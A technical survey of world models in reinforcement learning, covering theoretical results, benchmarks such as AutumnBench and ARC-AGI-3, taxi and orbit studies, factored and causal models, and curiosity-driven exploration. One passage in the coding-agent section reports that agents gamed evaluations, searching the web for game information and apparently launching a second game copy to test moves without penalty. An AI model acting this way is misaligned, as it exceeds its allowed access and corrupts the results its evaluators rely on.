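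Their earlier, shorter paper describes a method for a single decision. It requires that the agent choose exactly optimal policies, that the environment have no hidden common causes, and that the experimenter know the reward function and which variables are directly connected to the agent's decision. The method recovers the causes and probabilities of every variable except those that the decision changes directly, such as the position of a block just after a robot pushes it. This version therefore omits the immediate effect of an action, which a planner needs most.

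### New goals in the same environment

*General agents need world models* drops the changes to the environment and asks what an agent must know to reach many different goals in a single one. Richens, Everitt and Abel assume a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as "reach the key, then the door", or offer a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal,

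P(success of the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an approximation of the transition function P(s′ | s, a). For small δ and large n, the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that moving right from a certain cell succeeds with probability 0.8, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent to succeed either at most k times in the next 100 attempts or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one option. An optimal agent chooses the more likely one, so as the observer raises k, the agent switches from the second option to the first at k = 80. The observer can then estimate the probability as 80/100.

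An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) might switch as early as 78 or as late as 82, which puts the estimate off by about 0.02. With 10,000 attempts, the error would be about 0.002. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate on very long goals must therefore encode accurate transition probabilities, even if it often fails.

The theorem allows large relative errors in the probabilities of rare transitions, so an agent could meet the standard without knowing that one step in 10,000 ends in a trap. Richens, Everitt and Abel also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the outcome of its next action doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

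The method was tested on agents trained on random trajectories in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted transition function still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, with an average error roughly proportional to 1/√n.

The two results require different knowledge. An agent that knows the full transition function can plan for any goal in the maze with the light and the gate without knowing which controls the other. It needs this knowledge only when someone changes the maze. An accurate transition function for every state and action is therefore enough for level 3 tests (other policies in familiar configurations), but level 4 tests (new configurations) can also require knowledge of the causal relations within a state.

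### What the theorems do not settle

The theorems apply to agents far more capable than those in the held-out tests. Richens and Everitt assume an agent that behaves near-optimally after every mixture of local interventions on every variable of the environment. The best quadrotor policy often crashed when only the number of panels changed. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes has some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

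Another objection is that the theorems concern information, not how a network works, so they can't distinguish a learned rule from a memorised table. A table of the best action for every possible change would also satisfy them, because an experimenter could reconstruct the causal network from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. In practice, though, the table would be impossibly large. If each of 20 yes-or-no variables can be left alone, reversed or fixed at either value, there are 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, before counting mixtures of them.

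The theorems also describe the agent's overall behaviour, which need not match the predictions of the network its designers call the world model. For example, TD-MPC2 solved CartPole even though its transition model was inaccurate.

The theorems imply that an agent has a model if it is competent across a wide range of goals or changes. They do not imply that a network with low prediction error, or with good results in 20 new mazes, has learned causal structure. Only tests of that network can provide evidence that it has.

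### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Few such tests have used reinforcement-learning world models, apart from the pendulum interventions on TD-MPC2. Two better-known lines of work instead test language models and networks trained to continue sequences.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase test procedure called WorldTest. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment freely, without rewards, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. When the agent decides it is ready, it moves to a modified version of the environment with an explicit goal. The score depends only on what the agent does in this second phase, so the procedure can compare people with AI systems of any internal design.

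AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different outcomes. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- **Prediction:** the agent watches a sequence with parts of the images hidden, and picks the missing part of the last image from six options.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report when. Late answers earn partial credit, and early ones earn nothing.
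- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

Change detection is the most direct test of whether the agent learned a rule, because the agent has to notice that an outcome would not have occurred under the old rules. It cannot detect the change from a low reward, since the first phase has no reward.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. These are language models that read the grid as text, not world models trained by reinforcement learning. People did better than all five on every type of task.

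The comparison favours people, however. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had one attempt. If five of the 20 people solved a planning problem, it would count as solved in the human score. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because some paid participants make little effort, so the results are better read as comparing the models with attentive people than with the average participant.

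People and models explored differently. People used the reset at least once in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used it in 31 of the 43 environments and o3 never used it in three. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done just before it. On a 0-to-1 measure of this overlap, people averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.19 to 0.36.

Resets let an agent run a controlled experiment by returning to the same state and changing a single action. Without a reset, the state will usually have changed in other ways by the time the agent tries the other action. Resets may explain part of the human advantage, but Warrier and colleagues observed only an association. One could test this explanation by taking away people's reset button or by requiring the models to use theirs.

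The models also had trouble revising the rules they had inferred. In the prediction task, they sometimes identified that an observation contradicted an earlier rule but still used that rule to answer.

Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI systems can do at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that current models would do considerably better on AutumnBench.

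### Taxi routes with detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network that predicts turns has learned a map. The study represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way connections. Transformers learned to predict a taxi's next turn from sequences that give its starting point and destination, followed by its turns, such as "north, north-east, east". The transformers receive no reward and predict an action rather than a state, so they are not reinforcement-learning world models. But to predict legal turns, they need to track the taxi's location and which streets leave it.

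Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues explain why this is weak evidence, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives all seven columns equal probability makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

They therefore introduced stricter measures. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The compression score measures how often the model accepts the same continuations after both routes. The distinction score applies to two routes that lead to different situations. It takes the continuations that are legal after only one of the routes and measures the share that the model also accepts after only that route.

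They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. This is a level 3 test, because the streets are the same but the turns no longer come from the usual policy. The last four columns give the percentage of trips that reached the destination by legal turns, for different shares of replaced turns:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
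|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The models trained on efficient routes almost always reached their destinations, but failed when even a tenth of their turns were changed. The model trained on random walks, which include turns no efficient driver would make, did much better. It had more data than the others, but the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. A model of the same architecture and size, trained on varied shortest paths, did no better than the model trained on plain shortest paths, despite having 14 times as much data.

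Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

They concluded that even the random-walk model was far from having learned the street map. When they tried to draw the map implied by its routes, they had to add impossible streets, including some that crossed over others. A correct map with the same rate of random errors produced a much more realistic drawing.

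### A faithful map that the model sometimes misreads

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activations and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged these activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the network's internal state. They could use these directions to identify the taxi's current location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

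They then intervened using these directions. With the taxi one move from its destination, they removed the direction for its actual location and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections. This result is stronger evidence than the similar test on IRIS, which had no such comparison.

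The model had also learned most of the connections between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection and then gave the model a turn. For 77% of streets, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. A linear probe recovered the correct next intersection for 89% of legal turns at intersections not used to fit the probe.

The failures arose mainly because the model lost track of the taxi's location. It represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space where 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then predicts a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

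The signal was weakest when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of states in ordinary routes but 5.4% in the test that produced the impossible map, so a lack of coverage is part of the cause.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct location after every move. When three-quarters of the turns were replaced by the ones to which the model assigned the lowest probability, this correction raised the success rate from 63% to 72%. It also raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its location therefore accounts for some of the model's failures, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed after the correction.

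The new analysis supports the original conclusion about the models trained on efficient routes. In those models, fewer than one in five intersections could be identified reliably, and a probe found the correct next intersection for at most 24% of turns. Training on this narrow data produced a poor map, while training on random walks produced a good one, which agrees with the results from Four Rooms.

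A world model that fails to track its position can harm an agent as much as one with a wrong map, since both produce wrong rollouts, but the remedies differ. A model with missing streets needs recordings of those streets, while one with poor tracking may need more long routes that are still far from their destination. The training objective also matters. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one of which was also trained to predict its own next latent state, as many reinforcement-learning world models are. This raised the share of turns for which a probe found the correct next intersection from 82% to 95%.

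### Planetary orbits

Vafa and other colleagues applied a different test to orbital mechanics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate according to his law of gravity. They searched for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces, and the one they found made no physical sense.

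A model can predict a planet's next position well by fitting an ellipse to its recent path, without learning the law of gravity. Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them. But if the star's mass doubled, the old ellipse would be wrong, and the model would need the law to predict the new path. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this contrast to study the failure of transformers to learn the law. It notes that the law did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and examines the role of the transformer's inductive biases.

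This transformer is even further from a reinforcement-learning world model than the taxi network, because its data contains no actions. The force test also measures how the model adapts to a new task, which may not reveal everything it uses to predict orbits. In the taxi study, tests of the model's output also suggested an incoherent map, although its internal map was mostly correct. However, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models with better results on this kind of test also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules. The orbit model did not apply the law of gravity when a new task required it, even if it represents that law internally.

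## Models with built-in structure: causal graphs, factors, contexts and programs

When several rules fit the recordings, the design of a world model influences which one it learns. Designers can use this by building in something they already know about the environment. PLDM applies one local rule at every point of a maze, and WARC trains on rotated copies of each transition. Both could predict some situations that their data did not contain. But the built-in assumption has to be true. In a game where objects fall, WARC's rotated copies would also show them falling sideways.

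### Factored models

A factored model describes the state by several variables and predicts each one from only a few others, called its parents. For each action, *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) writes the transition probability as a product,

P(s′ | s) = Π P(s′ᵢ | uᵢ), multiplied over all variables i,

where uᵢ stands for the current values of variable i's parents. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a table of the full state needs 2²⁰ rows for each action, or about a million. If every variable has three parents, 20 tables of eight rows are enough, so the agent has to learn 160 rows instead of a million.

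*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the advantage with a story in which each state is a pair (tree fallen, food across the stream), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An agent once crossed a stream on a fallen tree and found food on the other side, so it knows that (1, 1) leads to food. On another occasion, it pushed over a decaying tree and gained nothing, but it saw that pushing changed (0, 0) into (1, 0). It is now in (0, 1), with a decaying tree standing beside a stream and food on the far bank.

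An agent that only replays its recorded transitions can learn that (1, 1) is valuable. But it has never pushed a tree in state (0, 1), so it has no basis for estimating the value of pushing this one. A factored model can learn that pushing fells the tree whether or not food is nearby, and so predict that pushing now leads to (1, 1).

This prediction also assumes that pushing the tree does not affect the food. The model has to assume this because the agent has never pushed a tree when there was food across the stream. If the falling tree would crush the food, the model would be wrong, and the recordings would not reveal the error.

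Value functions can generalise too, but they don't split into parts as neatly as transitions do, which is one reason to learn a model first. For example, crossing a fallen tree is worth something only if there is food on the other side. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* explains that, in general, the value function depends on every variable that influences a reward, even indirectly.

Young and colleagues prove a theorem about this for deterministic environments with a known reward function. They compare two ways of using recordings to narrow down the possible value functions:

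- **Through a model:** discard every transition function that contradicts the recordings, and keep the optimal value functions of those that remain.
- **Directly:** discard every value function that violates the Bellman equation on a recorded transition. This equation requires an action's value to equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action.

Using a model never leaves more candidates than the direct method, and sometimes leaves fewer. If the learner has no prior knowledge and considers every transition function possible, the two methods leave the same candidates, so the model helps only if it has some structure.

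The proof uses a small example in which the state consists of a countdown from 2 to 0 and two switches that do not affect each other. The agent earns 1 if both switches are on when the countdown reaches 0. The recordings contain six transitions, in which the agent tries each of three actions once with both switches off and once with both on. They show that one action flips the first switch, another flips the second, and the third changes neither. Because the switches are independent, these six transitions determine what happens in all 24 combinations of state and action before the final step, so only one value function remains possible.

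The direct method cannot rule out a value function that is zero everywhere before the final step. None of the six transitions earns a reward, so zero values satisfy the Bellman equation on all of them. Zero values would be correct if every action turned both switches off. The recordings contradict this, but the equation compares only values, not states. An agent that starts with both switches off can actually turn them on in two moves.

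To see whether ordinary neural networks benefit in the same way, Young and colleagues used mazes of 3 × 3 cells. All agents learned from every transition in the eight single-wall mazes, plus varying amounts of data from two-wall mazes, and were tested on the two-wall mazes. One agent was DQN trained only on this recorded data, and the others were DQN trained on rollouts from a learned model. An agent failed if most of its 30 trained copies chose a wrong action in any cell.

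| Data from the two-wall mazes | Recordings only | Model, 1-step rollouts | Model, 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the cell furthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

With data only from the path to the goal, the model could fill in the outcomes of actions missing from the recordings. With data from a single cell, only the ten-step rollouts were long enough for the agent to discover the path. Every rollout started from a recorded state, so none took place in a two-wall maze, and the last row therefore doesn't show that the model itself failed. Young and colleagues point out that planning at decision time would help, since the agent could start its rollouts from its current maze.

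The model in this experiment was a plain network with no built-in factors. From training on eight different wall positions, it learned that only the cell the agent is entering matters. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on varied configurations than for building in factors.

The same network also did well when agents collected their own data. In one task, each episode took place in a newly generated maze, and in another, the agent had to switch on all the buttons in a grid. Once these tasks were complex enough, DQN performed clearly better with the learned model than with replayed transitions. In an open grid where the agent saw only an arbitrary label for its current cell, the model had no structure to learn and fell further behind replay as the grid grew.

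In another task, learned models sometimes led to better policies than the true simulator. The agent earns a reward only when the ends of n pipes are active at the same moment, which random actions achieve with probability 1/nⁿ, or about one in 387 million for nine pipes. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward when most but not all of the ends were active, and this error guided the agent towards the solution. Models trained for an intermediate time worked best. As with TD-MPC2 in CartPole, the agent could earn a high return with an inaccurate model.

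Factoring is most useful when a scene contains many objects. Ten objects with 20 possible positions each have 20¹⁰ joint arrangements, about ten trillion, but only 200 combinations of one object and one position. Objects affect one another when they touch, so a realistic model needs local factors. Two balls, for example, move independently except when they collide, when each one's motion depends on the other. *Mocoda* (Pitis, Creager and Mandlekar, 2022) shows that knowing this local structure can exponentially reduce the data needed to train a model, and that such a model provably generalises.

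This is one of the strongest theoretical results in favour of object-centric models, but it assumes that the local structure is known. A system that starts from camera images must first separate the objects and work out which ones interact. Factoring also helps mainly with new combinations of familiar parts, not with predicting how a ball heavier than any in the data will move.

### Context-aware models

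A context-aware model infers hidden parts of the configuration, such as mass, from recent transitions, on the assumption that they stay constant within an episode. One network, g, summarises the last few transitions as a short list of numbers z, and another predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z:

z = g(recent transitions), then p(s′ | s, a, z).

Researchers have used the name context-aware dynamics model for this design since 2020.

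For example, a push of 4 newtons on a frictionless table accelerates a 1 kg block at 4 m/s² and a 2 kg block at 2 m/s². If the blocks look alike and are equally common in the training data, a model given only the current state and action minimises its squared error by predicting 3 m/s², which is wrong for both. A context-aware model can infer from one push which block it is and predict the result of the next push correctly.

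This does not show that the model can handle a new mass. A 4 kg block would accelerate at 1 m/s². The model predicts this correctly if g has learned to divide force by acceleration, but it predicts 2 m/s² if g has only learned to sort blocks into "light" and "heavy". Both versions have zero error on the training blocks, so only a test with other masses can distinguish them.

Until the agent touches the block, z contains no information about its mass. A subtler problem arises if different policies produced the recordings for different blocks. If an operator always pushed the light block gently and the heavy one hard, the network could recognise the block from the force of the push and ignore how the block moved. It would do well on new recordings from the same operator but fail when a planner pushed the light block hard. Using the same mixture of policies for every configuration prevents this.

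Agents such as DreamerV3 already carry a memory from step to step, so they could in principle infer a hidden property without a separate context network. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* shows that such a memory can matter a great deal but can also be unreliable. In one of its tasks, a door opens three steps after an agent operates it. The method could not find this mechanism with a history shorter than three steps. With a long enough history, prediction error fell by up to a factor of seven, but recall rose only to about 0.6.

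The study also tested a network with memory in a corridor where two agents have to let each other pass. This network predicted the agents' speeds 10 to 1,000 times more accurately than a similar one without memory where they stopped and started, but no more accurately where they moved fast. In a navigation task with two to four agents, the version with memory had about ten times the error of most other designs. These experiments concern delays and missing information in particular tasks, so they do not show whether a network with memory can identify a new mass or friction.

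### Causal graphs

The causal graph in a world model can be specified by the designer or learned from data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* tests the second option in three simulated tasks: opening two doors in the right order, navigating without collisions, and passing in a narrow corridor. In the expert demonstrations, each agent replaces its action with a random one with probability σ, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 across datasets.

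To find the graph, an algorithm called PCMCI+ checks whether one variable still helps to predict another at the next step after it has accounted for other likely causes. Each check produces a p-value, which is small if the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. With the study's settings, the method converts it into a weight of about

α / (α + p), where α = 0.005.

A p-value of 0.0001 gives a weight of 0.98, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.01. The main model multiplies each input by the largest weight among that input's outgoing links. This reduces inputs that seem to influence nothing to almost zero and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

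The researchers trained 1,240 models on 295 datasets. Five of the six designs used a discovered graph, and the sixth was an ordinary network without one. If the graph helps, models with more accurate graphs should make better predictions when agents behave in unfamiliar ways.

Across all the runs, the opposite seemed to be true: worse graphs went with better predictions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The following invented numbers show how it arises:

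| | Graph error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, many random actions | 1 | 10 |
| Task A, few random actions | 2 | 12 |
| Task B, many random actions | 8 | 1 |
| Task B, few random actions | 10 | 2 |

Within each task, the model with the more accurate graph also predicts better. Across all four rows, lower graph error is associated with higher prediction error, but only because the tasks differ in both kinds of error. In the real study, the number of variables and the typical size of the errors differed about tenfold between tasks.

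Among comparable runs, graph error and prediction error had a correlation of +0.59 when the agents followed an adversarial policy. This is weaker evidence for the graph than it seems, because the ordinary network showed a correlation of +0.69 with the accuracy of the graph that PCMCI+ had found in its training data, even though it never received that graph.

The common cause is σ. More random actions make the true causal links easier to find, and they also teach any network more about what actions do. When the researchers held σ fixed, the correlation dropped to −0.01. (The paper also lists σ among the things that comparable runs had in common, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.)

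In a direct comparison, too, none of the designs with a graph predicted significantly better overall than the ordinary network, and the one with memory did worse. Some of the paper's other results are more favourable. When the training actions were almost entirely random, the main model's error was about a tenth of the ordinary network's in two of the three tasks. The graph may therefore help in particular settings, even though it shows no general benefit.

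The null result also comes from a fairly crude use of the graph, in which an input that affects a door but not an agent's position still reaches the prediction of both. In the two-door task, 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs stayed open at every value of σ, so the model differed little from one without a graph. A factored model, which gives each variable its own parents, would be a stronger test of whether causal structure helps.

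The graph helped most clearly when the two-door environment changed after training. The table shows the main model's error divided by the ordinary network's, so a value below 1 means the model with the graph had the lower error.

| Change to the environment | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Longer room, with part of the state hidden | 0.53 |
| Open door closed and closed door open (error in the agents' own states) | 0.007 |
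| Agents that walk into an outer wall reappear on the opposite side | 1.03 |

In the longer room, the graph helped only when part of the state was hidden. When the agents could see everything, it made predictions worse by suppressing useful inputs. A different design that used the same graph had 2.66 times the ordinary network's error, so the graph's benefit also depends on the architecture.

The swapped doors produced by far the largest effect. Every model predicted the doors very badly, but in the ordinary network the unfamiliar door states also disrupted the predictions for the agents, with an error of 2.37, compared with 0.03 for the main model. The graph kept the errors in the door predictions from spreading to the agent predictions. The graph made no difference when agents could walk through the outer walls, because it specifies which variables matter but not the rule that relates them.

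The study found a similar pattern in tic-tac-toe. In normal games, the board shows whose turn it is, so a network can confuse the two. When one player moved twice in a row, a model with a causal mask predicted the result as accurately as for legal moves, while a model without one predicted poorly. But when the researchers changed the rules so that marks fell to the bottom of the board, every model failed, including one with the correct graph for the original game. This failure is expected in a level 5 test.

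These results are consistent with the theorems on causal models, which do not imply that giving a network a causal graph will make it adaptable.

### World models written as code

A program can express a rule such as "move unless a wall blocks" exactly, for any maze. The difficulty is finding the right program. Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run software, now do this for unfamiliar games. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a system that works as follows:

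1. The agent plays a few moves and writes a Python simulator of the game.
2. A checking program replays all recorded actions in the simulator and compares the predicted frames with the real ones.
3. The agent corrects any mismatch, then simplifies the code by replacing special cases with general rules.
4. It searches in the simulator for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
5. Another program executes the plan in the real game and stops as soon as a frame differs from the prediction.

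The network's weights don't change during the game. The agent learns only by revising the code and its notes, and it can run the simulator any number of times without using up moves.

Passing the replay check does not make a program correct. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, give the example of a game in which every wall seen so far is in column 7. The recordings then fit both "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7". In Python, the two rules for pushing a box to the right could look like this:

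```python
def rule_a(col, walls):
    return col if col + 1 in walls else col + 1

def rule_b(col, walls):
    return col if col == 6 else col + 1
```

Suppose the recordings show a box moving from column 3 to 4, 5 and 6, and then staying at 6. Rules A and B both reproduce every step. If the next level has a wall in column 5, a box in column 4 will stay there under rule A but move into the wall under rule B. A neural network trained in only one maze has the same problem.

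Simplifying the code does not necessarily help, since rule B is slightly shorter. It helps once the agent has seen walls in several places, because rule B then needs a special case for each place while rule A stays the same.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a natural test for this method because later levels apply the same rules to new layouts. In May 2026, Rodionov's system completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and scored 58.1% for efficiency relative to human players. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed 8 games and scored 41.3%. The agent played each game once, with no information from earlier attempts.

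The results varied considerably. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program too early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

Earlier versions of the test were unfair because agents could find out which game they were playing and search the web for information about it. One agent also appears to have started a second copy of a game to try out moves without penalty. Rodionov discarded those results, removed the game's name from the agent's environment and blocked general internet access.

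These scores don't show which part of the system produced them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) compared four versions. The first only had to describe the game's rules in text. The second also had to maintain a simulator, the third also received prompts to simplify it, and the fourth added a fixed program structure and the replay check. Each version played all 25 games with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort.

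The version with the replay check came first in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used much more computation. Requiring a simulator did not help by itself. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better than the version with only a simulator. Prompts to simplify the code improved the score in three of the four settings. A stronger language model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than any of these components.

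The comparison is limited because every version could write and run Python, so even the text version could test an idea with a short script. The version with the replay check also had templates and a fixed interface, which may account for part of its advantage.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with the replay check completed every level of the public games and scored about 99%. At the highest reasoning effort, the text version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human players. A strong enough language model therefore no longer needs a permanent simulator to do well on these games.

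In October, Zhao and colleagues reported that their agent, MEMENTO 3, scored 100% on the public games with 44% as many actions as humans. The agent first writes the rules in plain language and then turns them into code. It accepts a new version only if the code reproduces every recorded frame and the language model judges that it matches the written rules. A written rule such as "a box stops at a wall" makes the intended generalisation explicit, but it can be as wrong as the code.

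All these scores come from the 25 public games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes as an easier demonstration set. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the games, so its training data may include information about them. Rodionov therefore concludes only that agents have saturated the public set. Neither of his papers reports results on private games.

Completing a game is also an indirect test of the world model, because an agent that mispredicts the first moves of a new level can repair its program and still finish. Counting the wrong predictions at the start of each level, before any repair, would measure more directly how well the rules carried over to a new layout.

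The method also requires the games to be deterministic. If an action has random outcomes, even a correct simulator can fail to reproduce the recorded frames exactly, so the check would have to compare probabilities. One result on continuous motion is encouraging. In the Atari game Pong, a controller based on MEMENTO 3's learned model won all three test games 21–0.

MEMENTO 3 can also maintain several programs that all reproduce the recordings. It picks one for each round of planning and checks the others against what happens. In the box example, pushing the box towards a wall in column 5 would be enough to eliminate rule B.

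## Exploration that gathers the missing evidence

The push that eliminates rule B is informative because the two rules predict different outcomes. An agent can look for such actions systematically by repeating a loop:

1. Train the world model on all the data collected so far.
2. Estimate how unreliable its predictions are for different states and actions.
3. Plan, or train a policy, to reach the places where they are least reliable.
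4. Act there in the real environment, add the outcomes to the data and start over.

Researchers call the estimate in step 2 a curiosity reward. It replaces the task reward or adds to it, and its definition determines what data the agent collects.

### Three curiosity rewards

The simplest curiosity reward is the model's prediction error,

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²,

where s′ is the real next state and ŝ′ the predicted one. The agent can calculate this only after it has acted, so it can't use the error directly to compare plans it has not tried.

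Ensemble disagreement avoids this problem. If K models f₁ to f_K predict the next state and f̄ is their average prediction, the reward is

r = (1/(K − 1)) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖², summed over the K models.

Suppose a box is in column 4, next to a wall in column 5, where no wall has appeared before. Five models predict that a push will leave the box in columns 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5, so their disagreement, which is the exploration reward, is 0.3. Once they have trained on the real outcome, all five should predict column 4, and the reward falls to zero. Disagreement can be calculated without the real outcome, so an agent can look for it inside rollouts. Plan2Explore (2020) trains an exploration policy on rollouts in this way.

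Action information rewards transitions whose outcome reveals which action the agent took:

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ β(a | s).

Here β is the probability of the action in the recorded data, and q is its probability when the next state is also known. In the corridor where the behaviour policy goes right 98% of the time, the next state always reveals the action, so q is 1. A left move scores log₂(1/0.02) = 5.6 bits and a right move only 0.03. The average over the recordings is 0.14 bits, the same mutual information that limits how much a model can gain from the action.

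### How these rewards can mislead an agent

Suppose a pixel on a television screen switches at random between 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching, since its reward everywhere else shrinks as it learns. This is known as the noisy TV problem.

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, explains that disagreement is less vulnerable because the models in an ensemble come to agree on how a random outcome is distributed. If each model learns from 100 separate observations of the pixel, the variance of their predictions is about 0.0025, and after 10,000 observations it falls to 0.000025. Action information is zero from the start because the pixel carries no information about the action.

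Disagreement fails when the models make the same wrong prediction, as when all the corridor models ignore the action. The agent then has no incentive to collect the left moves that would correct them. Prediction error would detect the mistake, but only after the agent went left for some other reason. Taking some actions at random is a simple protection. Action information is less affected because its two probabilities come from the recordings, not from the world model's predictions.

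A reward can also lead the agent to data that is new but of little use. Bateman and colleagues suggest that exploration far from the existing data creates "islands" that the model can't connect to what it has already learned. If an expert always approaches a block from the left, recordings of the arm waving in a distant corner may do little to help the model predict what happens when the arm approaches slightly too high.

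### Resampling and new data in MMBench2

Before collecting anything, researchers can use the data they have more evenly. In MMBench2, the 20 tasks with the most frames account for 26% of the total and the 20 with the fewest for only 0.7%, so sampling frames at random gives the average task in the first group 37 times as much training. Hansen and Wang continued training their model while sampling every task equally often. They tried this for the encoder and decoder, for the transition model, and for both:

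| Part trained with even sampling | Change in image quality (dB) | Change in action-shuffle ratio | Change in rollout gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | +0.46 | +0.02 | +0.42 |
| Transition model | −0.01 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
| Both | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.88 |

All three of their warning signs for unreliable predictions also fell, most of all when both parts trained on evenly sampled data. As a control, the near-zero entries show that extra training with the old sampling did not improve image quality or make the model respond more to actions.

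These are level 2 results because they come from new trajectories in the 200 training tasks. On the ten new tasks, sampling evenly raised the action-shuffle ratio from 1.12 to 1.29, but images and rollouts were as poor as before.

Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories in each new task. Their curiosity reward was one of the warning signs, the change in a predicted latent state after decoding and re-encoding. The planner searched for the 32-step action sequence with the highest reward, executed 16 steps and planned again. For comparison, they also collected data from random actions, experts, people with a keyboard, and an agent that did nothing. After retraining on each dataset, they tested the models on separate expert and human trajectories:

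| Data for retraining | Rollout gain, expert trajectories (dB) | Rollout gain, human trajectories (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| No movement | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +1.7 | +3.6 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +2.7 | +3.4 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.6 | +3.0 | 0.362 |
| Human | +2.2 | +5.6 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +3.4 | +4.6 | 0.390 |

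A world model trained on a curious agent's data predicted expert trajectories as well as one trained on the expert's own data. This level 3 result is impressive because the curious agent never saw the expert. On human trajectories, however, training on data from random actions worked slightly better than training on the curious agent's data. The best training data therefore depends on which policy the model will have to predict.

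The planning scores are less reliable because they come from only three episodes per task. The ranking was different on ten familiar tasks. Data without any movement raised the score from 0.256 to 0.316, while all the data together raised it to only 0.308, less than curiosity data alone (0.332). If retraining also updated the imitation policy that gives the planner its first guess, data from random actions or no movement would have made that guess worse, even if it improved the world model.

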